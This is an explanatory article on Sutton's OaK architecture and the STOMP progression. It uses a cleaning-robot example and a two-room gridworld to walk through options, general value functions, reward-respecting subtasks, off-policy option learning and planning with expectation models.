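# The OaK Architecture and the STOMP Progression: How Sutton's Agents Would Set Their Own Subproblems

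## What kind of agent does Richard Sutton want to build?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found the field, wrote its standard textbook with Andrew Barto and won the 2024 Turing Award. OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is his design for an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs and sets itself problems. The design centers on the STOMP progression (SubTask, Option, Model, Planning), in which the agent takes a feature of its situation, learns a skill for bringing that feature about, and then learns to predict what the skill will do so that it can plan with it.

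Sutton wants to build an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he told an audience at MIT in May 2026 that the agent's mind should contain "nothing specific to the world" and guessed that its core might fit into about five pages of code. The agent would have to learn all its skills, concepts and knowledge of its surroundings from its own experience.

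### Reward, value and features

Suppose a robot cleans the floors of a house and recharges itself at a dock in the hall. Time is divided into short, equal steps. On each step, the robot receives an observation (readings from its camera, bump sensor and battery gauge) and a reward, which is a single number. It responds with an action, such as rolling forward or turning left. The environment is everything the robot interacts with, including the floor, the furniture and the people who drop crumbs. The reward is 1 on a step when the robot picks up dirt, −0.1 on any other step, to account for electricity, and −50 when the battery dies away from the dock. The robot's main task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. It gets no reward for docking itself, so docking matters only because it helps the robot avoid the −50 and gives it the charge to clean more.

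A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take, or the probability of taking each available action. A *value function* estimates how much future reward to expect from a situation if the robot follows a given policy:

v(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here s is the current situation, or state, r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by 0.9, and the tenth is multiplied by about 0.39. A robot with a low discount rate will clean until its battery runs out, because the penalty is too far away to count for much.

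The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets the robot learn something on every step, without waiting to see how the whole day turns out.

A house has too many possible states to list, so the robot describes each one with a *feature vector*, a short list of numbers. In this example, the features are battery charge (from 0 to 1), dirt in view (0 or 1) and dock in view (0 or 1). A *linear value estimate* multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, a half-charged robot that has dirt in view but no dock estimates its value at 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 5. It then picks up the dirt, earns a reward of 1 and sees the dock, and its new state has an estimated value of 4. The reward plus 0.9 × 4 is 4.6, so the first estimate was 0.4 too high. The learning rule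 changes each weight by the error times the feature times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the dirt weight falls from 3 to 2.96 and the battery weight from 4 to 3.98. The dock weight stays at 2 because the dock was not in view when the robot made the first estimate.

The last basic component is the *transition model*, which is learned and predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. With this model the robot can plan, which in this field means improving its values and policy by computing with predictions instead of moving around the house.

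### Options

A plan made of single wheel movements would take thousands of steps to get from the bedroom to the dock. People plan a journey in larger pieces, and Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave reinforcement learning a way to do the same. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of how an agent and its environment interact.) Their *option* has three parts: a set of states in which it is available, a policy to follow while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In one of their examples, a robot docks with its charger. For the cleaning robot, the docking option might be available whenever the dock is in sight, steer toward it, and stop when the robot arrives or loses sight of the dock. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the robot can choose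 between "turn left" and "go and dock" in the same way it would choose between two single actions.

To plan with an option, the robot needs an *option model*, which has two parts. The first is the discounted reward it can expect to collect while the option runs. The second is the probability that the option stops in each state, multiplied by γ for every step the option takes. Suppose docking from the hall takes exactly five steps, with a reward of −0.1 each. The reward part is then about −0.41, and the state part gives the docked state a weight of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If being docked has a value of 8, the value of choosing the option now is −0.41 + 0.59 × 8, or about 4.3. The robot can compare that value with its estimate for further cleaning without simulating any of the five steps.

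Planning in larger pieces can help considerably. Sutton and colleagues tested it in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move went in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. They supplied eight ready-made options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits, and gave the planner an accurate model of each. With the goal in a hallway, planning with the options found an optimal policy after two passes over the states. After the same two passes, planning with single moves had spread correct values only two cells from the goal. They acknowledged that this case was favorable because some of the options ended at the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never solve the problem, but combining them with single moves still helped a great deal, and good values covered the whole grid by the fourth pass.

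So the benefit depends on having the right options. The 1999 paper also cites work by Hauskrecht and others in which adding options slowed planning, and older research on a "utility problem" that arises when a planner has too many ready-made routines to consider.

The same paper also shows that an agent can learn about an option without running it, which researchers call off-policy learning. If the robot rolls toward the dock because there is dirt in that direction, its movements match what the docking option would have chosen, so it can use them to improve its estimates for docking. In the four rooms, this approach produced accurate option models faster than a method that waited for each option to finish. It also lets an agent learn about many options at once from a single stream of experience.

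An agent can also learn the option itself if someone gives it a subgoal. Sutton and colleagues assigned a number to each state where the option could stop, 1 for the target hallway and 0 for the others, and trained the option's policy to maximize the reward along the way plus the number at the end. The agent learned all eight hallway options this way while moving at random. But the researchers had picked the hallways. They wrote that they assumed the subgoals as given, and they listed the source of subgoals among the matters still poorly understood. For the cleaning robot, a person would have had to decide that docking was a skill worth having.

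### The Alberta Plan

Twenty-three years later, that gap was part of a research program. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) laid out twelve steps toward long-lived agents that predict and control their sensory signals in a world vastly more complex than themselves. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski expected the work to take five to ten years. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where all three are fellows, described the goal as an intelligence that also poses its own problems (*The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'*, 2022).

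Four commitments shape the plan, and each rules out a common practice elsewhere in the field. One is that the agent learns from *ordinary experience*, which means only the observations, actions and rewards of its own life. The cleaning robot would get no floor plan, no labeled pictures of docks and no demonstrations by an engineer. Sutton and colleagues grant that such help can improve performance, but they give it low priority because it does not grow with computing power. Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that in chess, computer vision and other fields, methods that exploit more computation eventually overtook methods that relied on built-in human knowledge. The reward also comes from outside the agent, and the plan does not address who should set it.

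*Temporal uniformity* means that the same algorithms run on every time step, with no training phase after which learning stops. If the owners rearrange the furniture, the robot learns the new layout with the same algorithms it used to learn the old one. The algorithms that create the agent's features and subtasks must also run on every step, so the agent never has a final list of subtasks that a designer could review once and approve. The three researchers say the rule is partly a discipline to keep the number of possible designs manageable, and that some situations may call for exceptions.

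The agent also has *limited computation*. A robot at the top of a staircase has to brake before it has worked out the best route, and a short time step leaves little room for thought. The plan therefore pairs slow planning with a fast policy, which can choose a harmless action to gain time while planning continues, much as a chess player waits to be sure of a move before making it.

Finally, the environment may contain *other agents*. The people in the house will respond to what the robot does, by moving a chair for it or shutting it out of the bedroom. The plan covers communication, cooperation and competition with such agents, and using one agent to extend the abilities of another.

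The design from which all this starts is the *base agent*, and it has four components:

- *Perception* turns the stream of observations into a state, the summary of past experience that every other component uses.
- *Reactive policies* choose actions. The primary policy serves the reward, and there may be others that maximize something else.
- *Value functions*, one for each policy, judge how things are going and drive the learning of that policy.
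- The *transition model* predicts the results of actions and options, and planning uses those predictions to improve the policies and value functions.

Perception, policies and value functions must all run on every step, while planning runs in the background whenever there is time. Sutton and colleagues considered the learning of values and policies the best understood part of the design. Perception was perhaps the least understood, because nobody yet knew how an agent should learn the state summary that works best for the other components.

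The base agent's components do not include subtasks. The agent has room for a docking policy beside the cleaning policy, but it has no mechanism for deciding to create one. The three researchers note this omission and add that subtasks may be the key to discovering useful options. They introduce subtasks at step 10, with the STOMP progression, and build OaK on it at step 11.

### Why the agent should make its own abstractions

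An option such as "go and dock" is an abstraction because it treats many sequences of movements as one thing. A feature such as "dock in view" does the same for many camera images. Engineers could write both by hand, and for a cleaning robot they probably would. Sutton wants the agent to create them itself because of what he and Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student, call the *big world hypothesis*.

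Javed presented an early version of the hypothesis in a seminar in March 2023. According to Amii's summary (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent could not represent the best value function or policy even with infinite data. This is a stronger claim than that data are scarce. Past a certain point, more cleaning would not help the robot, because the best policy does not fit in its memory. Sutton's favorite evidence is that the world contains other minds. Where the crumbs fall tomorrow depends on what several people decide to eat, and each of them is more complicated than the robot.

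An agent in this position has to approximate, and a good approximation depends on the agent's current situation. Weights that work well in a quiet house in January will work poorly during a summer party. Fixed weights have to be a compromise across all situations, so a robot can make better use of its small capacity by continually adjusting its weights to the part of the world it is in. Javed also argued in the seminar, from his own experiments and other people's, that algorithms that do well when a network has spare capacity can fail when it has none.

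The hypothesis thus leads fairly directly to continual learning, but self-made abstractions require a further argument, which Sutton and Javed gave in a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton argued that nobody can say in advance what the right abstractions are, since they depend on the world the agent finds itself in. Javed pointed to elite athletes, who have odd private terms for very specific things they do, and sometimes no term at all, so no coach could have given them the full set of abstractions. He also described a drone that is to fly by echolocation, like a bat. If people must prepare its data or its concepts, progress depends on someone first understanding echolocating flight.

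Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that newer self-driving car companies have done well by training largely in simulators that people built. Javed responded by asking how many engineers that took, and how often they had to repair the simulator after finding that it differed from the road. His reply is fair, but it implicitly concedes that abstractions made by designers work when enough skilled people maintain them. The dispute is then about how much engineering they need and how many situations they cover. Sutton also conceded a good deal in the same interview, saying that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, and that people will probably copy a trained robot's knowledge into the next robot instead of starting over.

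The hypothesis therefore supports an agent that can add to and revise its abstractions while it runs. It does not show that designers should supply no abstractions, or that the agent's choice among possible abstractions has to be unrestricted. Sutton made his own preference fairly clear at MIT, where he played a video of a baby going from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again. The Tech quoted him as saying, "In no way are all possible sub-problems built in."

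### From options to Oak Lab

The 1999 paper defined options but left open where their subgoals come from. In 2022 Sutton and colleagues set out the STOMP progression in a paper on a particular kind of subtask, then published the Alberta Plan, which placed STOMP and OaK in its roadmap. Sutton presented OaK at length in 2025, first in a keynote at the Reinforcement Learning Conference and later in an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. By then the progression had a fifth step at the start, constructing new features, according to the abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) describes as working from the big world hypothesis.

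An agent of this kind would choose for itself what to practice. Which subproblems would it set itself, and does anything in the design limit what they can be about, how long they can run, what means they can use, or how many there can be?

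## What is a reward-respecting subtask?

To practice docking, the cleaning robot needs a second problem, or subtask, with its own way of keeping score. It could count its steps or the distance it covers, and each way of scoring would teach it a different skill. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the agent keep counting its ordinary reward during the subtask, then add a value for the situation in which it stops. They called this a reward-respecting subtask. A robot that learned docking this way would still pick up crumbs on its way to the dock and avoid a dead battery, because both would affect its score.

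The robot learns skills to use in planning. When it plans, it rates an option by the reward it expects to collect on the way plus the value of the situation where the option stops. An option that loses a lot of reward or ends somewhere of little value will rarely beat the alternatives, so learning it is usually wasted effort. Sutton and colleagues therefore build both quantities into the subtask from the start.

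### General value functions

An ordinary value function predicts one thing, the agent's future reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, extended the idea so that a robot could use the same mathematics to learn about anything its sensors register. A *general value function*, or GVF, can add up any signal, which researchers call the *cumulant*. It can stop adding at any time, according to a stopping rule. And when it stops, it can add one last amount, the *stopping value*, which depends on the state at that moment. If stopping happens after k steps, the general value of state s is

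v(s) = E[ c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹cₖ + γᵏ⁻¹z(sₖ) ]

where c₁ is the cumulant on the next step, sₖ is the state in which the adding stops, and z is the stopping value.

The *Horde* paper gives several examples. To predict how many more moves a game will last, a player can use a cumulant of 1 per move and a stopping value of 0. A GVF for a race can stop at the halfway point, even though the runners carry on, or when a racer gets home for dinner, which may be all the racer's spouse cares about. To predict how bright the light will be at the end of a wall it is following, a robot can set the cumulant to 0 and use the light reading there as the stopping value.

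In each of these cases the behavior is fixed and the GVF predicts its result. To turn a GVF into a subtask, Sutton and colleagues fix the cumulant and the stopping value and let the agent vary its policy and its stopping rule, which together make up an option. For simplicity, they drop the third part of the 1999 definition, the set of states where the option is available. Solving the subtask means finding the option with the highest general value.

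The definition of a GVF does not require a subtask to relate to the agent's main task. The cleaning robot's subtask could be to make as much noise as possible or to bump into the same chair leg repeatedly, and both would be valid GVFs. The common subtasks in the research literature, including those based on curiosity, also fit the definition. GVFs therefore make it easy to compare subtasks but do not help an agent choose among them.

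### Four choices of cumulant and stopping value

| Task | Cumulant | Stopping value | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Reward | None | Stopping is not allowed |
| Shortest path to a subgoal | −1 on every step | 0 at the subgoal, −∞ elsewhere | At the subgoal |
| Eigenoption | Progress in one learned direction | 0 | Where no action promises further progress |
| Reward-respecting subtask | Reward | Estimated main-task value, altered for this subtask | Where stopping is worth at least as much as going on |

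In a shortest-path subtask, every step carries the same penalty, so the best option is the one that reaches the subgoal in the fewest steps, whatever lies on the way. The subgoal is often a bottleneck, such as a doorway the agent must pass through to get from one part of its world to another. Researchers have long used options that lead to bottlenecks to speed up learning, and *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (2025) still uses them as its baseline for that reason.

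In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) had the agent derive the subtasks for its eigenoptions from how its states connect to one another. In a later version, *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017), the agent learns these connections by estimating, for each state, how often it will soon visit every other state. The eigenvectors of the resulting table give the main directions in which the environment extends. In a long apartment, one direction might run from the front door to the back bedroom. For each direction, the agent sets itself a subtask in which a step forward earns a positive amount and a step back earns a negative one. Without discounting, these amounts add up to the difference between where the agent ends and where it began. The best option therefore goes as far as it can in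 that direction and stops when no action would take it further.

The main reward plays no part in any of this, which Machado, Bellemare and Bowling regarded as an advantage because the same options can serve many tasks. It also helps with exploration: *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* cites earlier work showing that a set of eigenoptions can greatly reduce the number of steps an agent needs to visit every state of a small environment. A robot that has just arrived in a house and hasn't found any dirt has very little reward to guide it, and might do better to learn its way from one end of the house to the other. The argument for respecting the reward is about planning, and it is strongest when the agent already knows something about where reward comes from.

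Researchers have not settled how much the main reward should count when an agent learns a skill. According to the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), Dayan and Hinton argued in 1993 that lower-level policies should not receive the main reward at all. A later design gave those policies both the main reward and one of their own, and other methods use only the main reward. The survey reports that reward-respecting options are much more effective for planning, but that nobody has yet examined the trade-offs thoroughly.

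The hallway subgoals that Sutton, Precup and Singh assigned in 1999 already counted reward along the way, but every reward in that test was zero, so counting it could not change what the agent learned. The 2022 proposal also replaces the hand-picked number for each stopping state with one based on the agent's own estimate of how good that state is.

### The stopping value and the bonus weight

Sutton and colleagues call a subtask reward-respecting if its cumulant equals the main reward and its stopping value depends on the estimated main-task value without being identical to it. Many subtasks qualify, but the paper concentrates on *feature attainment*, in which the agent tries to collect a lot of reward and to stop when one chosen feature is high. The feature may come from a designer or from inside a neural network.

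For feature i, the stopping value in state s is

zᵢ(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + Wᵢxᵢ(s)

The first term, w·x(s), is the ordinary linear value estimate. The second term subtracts feature i's contribution to that estimate. The third adds the contribution back using a different weight, the *bonus weight* Wᵢ, which is one of the highest values that feature i's weight has taken over time. The stopping value is therefore the agent's ordinary estimate, except that it weights feature i about as highly as the agent ever has.

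Suppose a simpler cleaning robot has only two features, dirt in view with a weight of 0.5 and dock in view with a weight of 0.2. The robot is learning to attain the dock feature, which has a bonus weight of 0.9. When it sees both dirt and the dock, both features equal 1, and the ordinary value is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The stopping value is 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.4. The difference between the two values, 0.7, is the *stopping bonus*, which also equals (Wᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s), or (0.9 − 0.2) × 1.

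If the robot can see the dock but no dirt, the bonus is still 0.7, but the stopping value falls to 0.9. If it can see dirt but no dock, there is no bonus, and the stopping value is the ordinary 0.5. The robot therefore has a reason to find the dock and to prefer a view of it that includes dirt. In a shortest-path subtask, the views of the dock with and without dirt would be equally good.

The bonus weight also sets how much reward the robot will give up to attain the feature. If each step without dirt lowers the total reward by 0.1, a stopping bonus of 0.7 offsets about seven extra steps, ignoring discounting, but not a dead battery at −50. A reward-respecting agent can therefore still sacrifice reward, and will sacrifice a great deal of it if the bonus weight is high enough.

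Feature attainment has a practical advantage for an agent that sees only part of its world. The robot only needs to recognize the dock to get it into view, whereas to reach a particular state it would need to know exactly which state it was in, including what was happening in rooms it could not see.

### Why the stopping value cannot be the ordinary estimate

If the bonus weight were 0.2, the same as the ordinary weight, the second and third terms of the formula would cancel, and the robot would receive its reward up to the moment it stopped plus its best estimate of all the reward after that. Maximizing that sum is the main task again, so solving the subtask would probably teach the robot nothing new, as Sutton and colleagues point out. An agent with several subtasks also needs a different stopping value for each, or it will solve the same problem several times.

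They found some support for this in an older method, the option-critic, which poses no subtasks, adjusts all its options directly to increase the main reward, and doesn't give the options stopping values of their own. When they used it to learn four options in a grid of four rooms, it rarely produced four that were both distinct and useful, and some of the options moved more or less at random in most of the grid. This evidence is fairly weak, because the option-critic also learns accurate values only for the states its options are likely to visit, which could by itself explain the aimless behavior everywhere else. They acknowledge that different stopping values would not completely fix the problem.

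Sutton and colleagues also think that, in general, a feature is worth a subtask only if its weight is sometimes high and sometimes low. For example, the robot gains little from being near the dock when its battery is full, but a lot when the battery is almost empty. A linear estimate cannot express this, because it gives the dock a single weight regardless of the charge. A robot that never stops learning can partly make up for that by raising the dock's weight as the battery drains and lowering it after a recharge. If it learns the docking option with a bonus weight from the high end of that range, the option will be ready when the battery runs low.

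Some features have a weight that never changes, such as a patch of carpet that always slows the robot down by the same amount. The robot can learn that weight once, and planning will never need to revise it. Since subtasks exist to help with planning, Sutton and colleagues conclude that a subtask for such a feature would be useless. The formula leads to the same conclusion, because the highest value of a constant weight is its usual value, so the stopping bonus is zero and the subtask becomes the same as the main task.

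### Two rooms and a hallway

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the idea with a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway one cell wide. The grid has 72 cells, not counting the goal. The agent starts in the left room and has to reach the goal in the right one. It moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time, and a move into a wall has no effect. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. A gray region lies between the start and the hallway, and every move that ends in it gives a reward of -1. All other moves give a reward of 0. The discount rate is 0.99.

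The best route goes down from the start, around the gray region, through the hallway and on to the goal. It takes 18 moves. Discounting starts with the second move, so the +1 at the end is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84, at the start.

The agent has one feature for each cell, which is 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. In the hallway, only the hallway's feature is active, so the stopping value there is the bonus weight, which the researchers set to 1. Everywhere else, the stopping value is the ordinary estimate, which was still zero in this demonstration because the agent had not yet learned anything about the main task.

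The agent can reach the hallway in 12 moves without touching the gray region, which gives a total of 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. Reaching the hallway in a single move would raise the total to 1, a gain of only about 0.1, while entering one gray cell would lower the total by about 0.9 or more after discounting. The agent that respects the reward therefore goes around the gray region, and its option covers the first 12 moves of a best route to the goal.

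The agent with a shortest-path subtask loses 1 for every move, gray or not, so it walks straight through the gray region. Both agents learn to reach the hallway, but the shortest-path agent learns a route that will almost never be useful in the main task. A larger bonus weight would make their routes more similar, because it multiplies the benefit of arriving early while the penalty for each gray cell stays at 1. With a bonus weight of 100, the reward-respecting option also took the shortest path.

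If the agent starts the reward-respecting option in the right room, close to the goal, the option takes it to the goal instead of the hallway. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and stopping in the hallway is also worth 1, so with discounting the nearer one is worth more. A subtask of feature attainment therefore encourages the agent to attain the feature without requiring it.

The example does not really test the condition that a feature's weight should rise and fall, because nothing in the two rooms ever changes. The goal is six moves from the hallway, so an agent that has mastered the main task will value the hallway at 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, and will have no reason to revise that value. The hallway's weight varies only because it starts at zero. The researchers also chose the bonus weight of 1, whereas an agent working alone would have to get it from a record of its own past weights.

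In the grid, feature attainment greatly narrows the search for useful skills. Suppose an option always makes the same move in a given cell and always either stops there or goes on. Four moves and two choices about stopping give eight combinations per cell, so the 72 cells allow 8⁷² possible options, or about 10⁶⁵. With one subtask for each feature, there are at most 72 subtasks to consider. Sutton and colleagues call this a partial solution to the problem of finding options, because the agent still has to decide which features to pursue.

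They also described feature attainment as arguably the paper's most novel and least proven idea, and said their main conclusions did not depend on it. Sutton's later design depends on it heavily. In the abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, OaK poses a subtask based on each feature it constructs, and in May 2026 The Tech quoted Sutton as saying, "Each feature produces a sub problem." In the two-room example, the researchers chose the hallway's feature from the 72 themselves.

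## How does a subtask become an option, a model and a plan?

A subtask only defines how behavior is scored. To use it, the cleaning robot has to learn an option that scores well, learn a model of that option and plan with the model. In the 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks, Sutton and colleagues carried out these steps one after another in the two-room grid, where the subtask was to attain the hallway feature with a bonus weight of 1. They expect a finished agent to run all the steps at once.

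### Learning the option

For each subtask, the agent learns two sets of numbers, a *critic* and an *actor*. The critic estimates the subtask value of each state, which is the score the agent can expect if it continues following the option from there. The actor is the option's policy. In the grid, the critic has one weight for each of the 72 cells, and the actor has 288 preferences, one for each of the four moves in each cell. A higher preference makes a move more likely. All the weights and preferences start at zero, so an untrained option moves at random.

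The critic also determines when the option stops. The rule is to stop in state s if

z(s) ≥ v(s)

where z(s) is the stopping value and v(s) is the critic's estimate of the value of carrying on. In the earlier example, a robot that saw both dirt and the dock had a stopping value of 1.4. If its critic puts the value of carrying on at 1.2, the robot stops. If there is a pile of crumbs just ahead and the estimate is 1.6, it carries on.

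Nobody has to specify where a docking run ends, and the stopping point can change as the robot's estimates change. The 2022 rule depends only on the current state and sets no time limit. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues allowed for options that time out, but such an option has to keep track of what has happened since it began.

The agent learns from the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between what it expected before a move and what it expects afterward:

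δ = c + βz + γ(1 − β)v′ − v

Here c is the reward for the move, v is the critic's estimate for the old state, and v′ is its estimate for the new one. β is 1 if the option stops in the new state and 0 if it carries on. The error is the difference between the old estimate and the sum of the reward and either the stopping value or the discounted value of carrying on.

Suppose the untrained agent is in the cell just left of the hallway and moves right. The reward is 0. The option stops because stopping in the hallway is worth 1, more than the critic's estimate there, which is still 0. The error is therefore 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The agent raises the critic's estimate for the old cell by the step size times the error, from 0 to 0.1. It also uses the error to raise the actor's preference for moving right in that cell and lower its preferences for the other three moves, which increases the probability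 of moving right from 25% to about 27%.

The next time the agent enters that cell from the one before it, stopping there is worth 0 and continuing is worth 0.1, so the option continues. The error is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and the earlier cell's estimate rises to about 0.01. Value spreads backward from the hallway one cell at a time, and the option gets longer. At first, the option would have stopped in any cell, because stopping and continuing were both worth 0.

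Sutton and colleagues repeated the training 100 times and averaged the results. The estimated value of the start cell began at 0 and became negative, because the near-random policy kept taking the agent into the gray region. It then rose toward 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895, the best possible value. The learned option stopped only in the hallway or at the goal.

### Learning about one behavior while following another

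During this training, the agent moved at random, choosing each direction a quarter of the time, instead of following the hallway option. It therefore had to learn the option off-policy, as the Alberta Plan requires for the STOMP progression.

Random behavior gives a distorted picture of the option, since it contains too many of the moves the option would avoid and too few of the moves it would make. The agent corrects for this with *importance sampling*. It multiplies each update by the ratio

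ρ = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the option would choose action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that the agent's actual behavior would. If a half-trained option moves right with probability 0.85 and makes each other move with probability 0.05, a random move to the right gets a ratio of 0.85/0.25 = 3.4, and any other move gets 0.2. Moves to the right make up a quarter of the data but count 3.4 times, so they have 85% of the total influence, as they would if the agent were running the option.

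The correction works only if the agent sometimes tries what the option would do. If the agent never moves right in some cell, no ratio can make up for the missing data. If it moves right once in a hundred times, the ratio is 85, and a single unusual result can badly distort the estimates. *Flexible Option Learning* (2021) uses the same ratio to update every relevant option from the one that is running. It notes that this method rules out options that always choose the same action in a given state, because such an option produces no data about the alternatives.

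The idea predates this use of the ratio. In *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions* (1998), Sutton, Precup and Singh had an agent learn the correct values of eight ready-made hallway options while moving at random, without ever running any of them. Their learning rule applied only to options that always choose the same action in a given state.

*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) used the importance-sampling ratio to extend the method to options that choose actions at random. In a four-room test, an agent again learned the values of hallway options without running them, and the policy based on those values earned the best possible reward per step. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proved that a method of this type converges if the set of options meets certain conditions.

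That proof covers a fixed set of options. The 2022 paper guarantees that its estimates become exact, but only if the agent has a separate entry for each state, explores enough and reduces its step sizes in the right way. An agent that keeps replacing its features and options won't meet any of these conditions for long. The Alberta Plan lists off-policy learning among the areas that still need improvement.

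### Learning what the option will do

Before the robot can plan with the option, it needs a model of it. In the docking example, the state part of the model covered each possible state, but a robot that cannot list its states has to predict features instead. The 2022 model therefore has these two parts:

- r̂(x, o) is the discounted reward the agent can expect while option o runs, starting from a state with features x.
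- n̂(x, o) is a list with one number for each feature. Each number is the feature's expected value when the option stops, multiplied by γ for every step the option takes.

For a perfectly learned hallway option that begins at the start cell, the reward part is 0, because the route avoids the gray region and doesn't reach the goal. In the second part, the hallway's number is 0.99¹², or about 0.886, and all the others are 0.

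The exponent is 12 here, although the same trip scored 0.99¹¹ in the subtask. The subtask adds its stopping value to the last reward, so both get the same discount. In planning, the hallway's value covers rewards that begin one move later, so it is discounted once more.

The agent learns the model with the temporal-difference error it already uses for the option. For the reward part, c is the reward and the stopping value is zero. For each feature, c is zero and the stopping value is γ times the feature's value in the new state. (The 2022 paper's printed rule omits this γ, but its definition of the model requires it, and the 1999 version of the rule includes it.) So every number in the model is a general value function.

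Sutton and colleagues trained five models in the two rooms, one for each of the four moves and one for the hallway option. The agent updated the models as it wandered at random for 50,000 steps. When the researchers planned with models from earlier in training, they found that about 20,000 steps of training were enough for near-optimal results. More training made the hallway option's model more accurate but did not improve planning much.

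So a model can be somewhat wrong and still be good enough to plan with, at least in a small world. But 20,000 steps in 72 cells is about 280 visits per cell, and a robot in a house won't experience most situations even once. It will have to generalize from similar situations it has experienced. This experiment did not test that, because each cell had its own feature.

The models could also become too large. A linear model needs a weight for every pair of features, plus one per feature for the reward, or 5,256 weights per option in the grid. An agent with 1,000 features and an option for each would need about a billion weights.

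A model can also go out of date when its option changes. If the robot finds a better way to dock, its old predictions describe a behavior it no longer has. In the experiment, the option stayed fixed while the agent learned the model, but OaK would change its features and options continually. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes a similar problem, called drift, in which the agent's description of its state changes and the option models must quickly adapt. The Alberta Plan calls learning models for given options conceptually clear but challenging and underexplored.

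### When an average is enough

The model predicts only the average of each feature, which seems to lose a lot of information. Suppose the docking option ends half the time with only the dock in view and half the time with only dirt in view. The model then predicts 0.5 for each feature, which matches neither outcome and doesn't show that the dock and dirt never appear together.

For planning, this need not matter. With a weight of 2 for the dock and 3 for dirt, the two possible endings are worth 2 and 3, or 2.5 on average. The averaged features give 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3, which is also 2.5. Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Expectation Models*, proved that this always works if the value function is linear in the features. The proof takes one line, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages:

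E[w·x] = w·E[x]

The result fails if the value function is not linear. Suppose the robot's value estimate also includes a bonus of 4 for seeing dirt and the dock together, which it computes by multiplying the two features. The averaged features then add 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 to the estimate, even though the robot never sees both together. Wan and colleagues suggest adding a third feature that is 1 only when both of the others are. The value function is then linear in the three features, and the third feature's average is 0, so the estimate is correct.

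The alternatives take more memory or computation. A model of the full distribution would have to represent how the features vary together. With 72 features, the averages take 72 numbers, a table covering every pair takes 5,184, and a table covering every group of three takes 373,248. A model that produces one random outcome at a time is compact, but the agent has to draw many outcomes to get a representative sample.

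The proof shows that an agent loses nothing by replacing a full distribution with its correct averages, but not that the agent can learn those averages correctly. Wan and colleagues constructed a two-state example with a single feature, in which learning from real data gave that feature a weight of 8.89 and planning with the best possible linear model gave it 0.953. They therefore recommended keeping the value function linear but letting the model be non-linear. In the two-room grid, a linear model could be exact because every cell had its own feature, so the good results there are weak evidence of how well linear models would work with features that many situations share.

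Wan and colleagues' result applied to evaluating a fixed policy. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues, 2021) extended it to planning that improves the policy, but found that the agent must plan with the values of states and cannot plan directly with the values of actions, which many reinforcement-learning methods store instead.

Suppose, for example, that the robot will find one crumb when it enters a room, equally likely to be on the left or the right. The robot will see the crumb and turn the correct way, so entering is worth a whole crumb. But the averaged features show half a crumb on each side, and the best single turn from that imaginary situation is worth only half a crumb. Updating an action's value requires picking the best next action from the averaged features, so the update undervalues entering. Updating a state's value avoids this mistake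 because actions are compared only in the state where the robot is choosing, and the averages are used to evaluate where each action leads.

### One step of planning

The agent now has a value estimate for the main task and a model of every action and option. Sutton and colleagues used a form of *value iteration*, in which the planner repeatedly picks a state, works out the best choice there and corrects the state's estimated value:

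w ← w + α [ maxₒ ( r̂(x, o) + w·n̂(x, o) ) − w·x ] x

The part inside the maximum is the *backed-up value* of choosing o, which is the predicted reward plus the value of the predicted features. Computing it once counts as one look-ahead. The planner computes it for every action and option, takes the highest result, and changes the weights w to move the state's estimated value toward that result. In the two-room example, the step size α was 1, so the new value replaced the old one.

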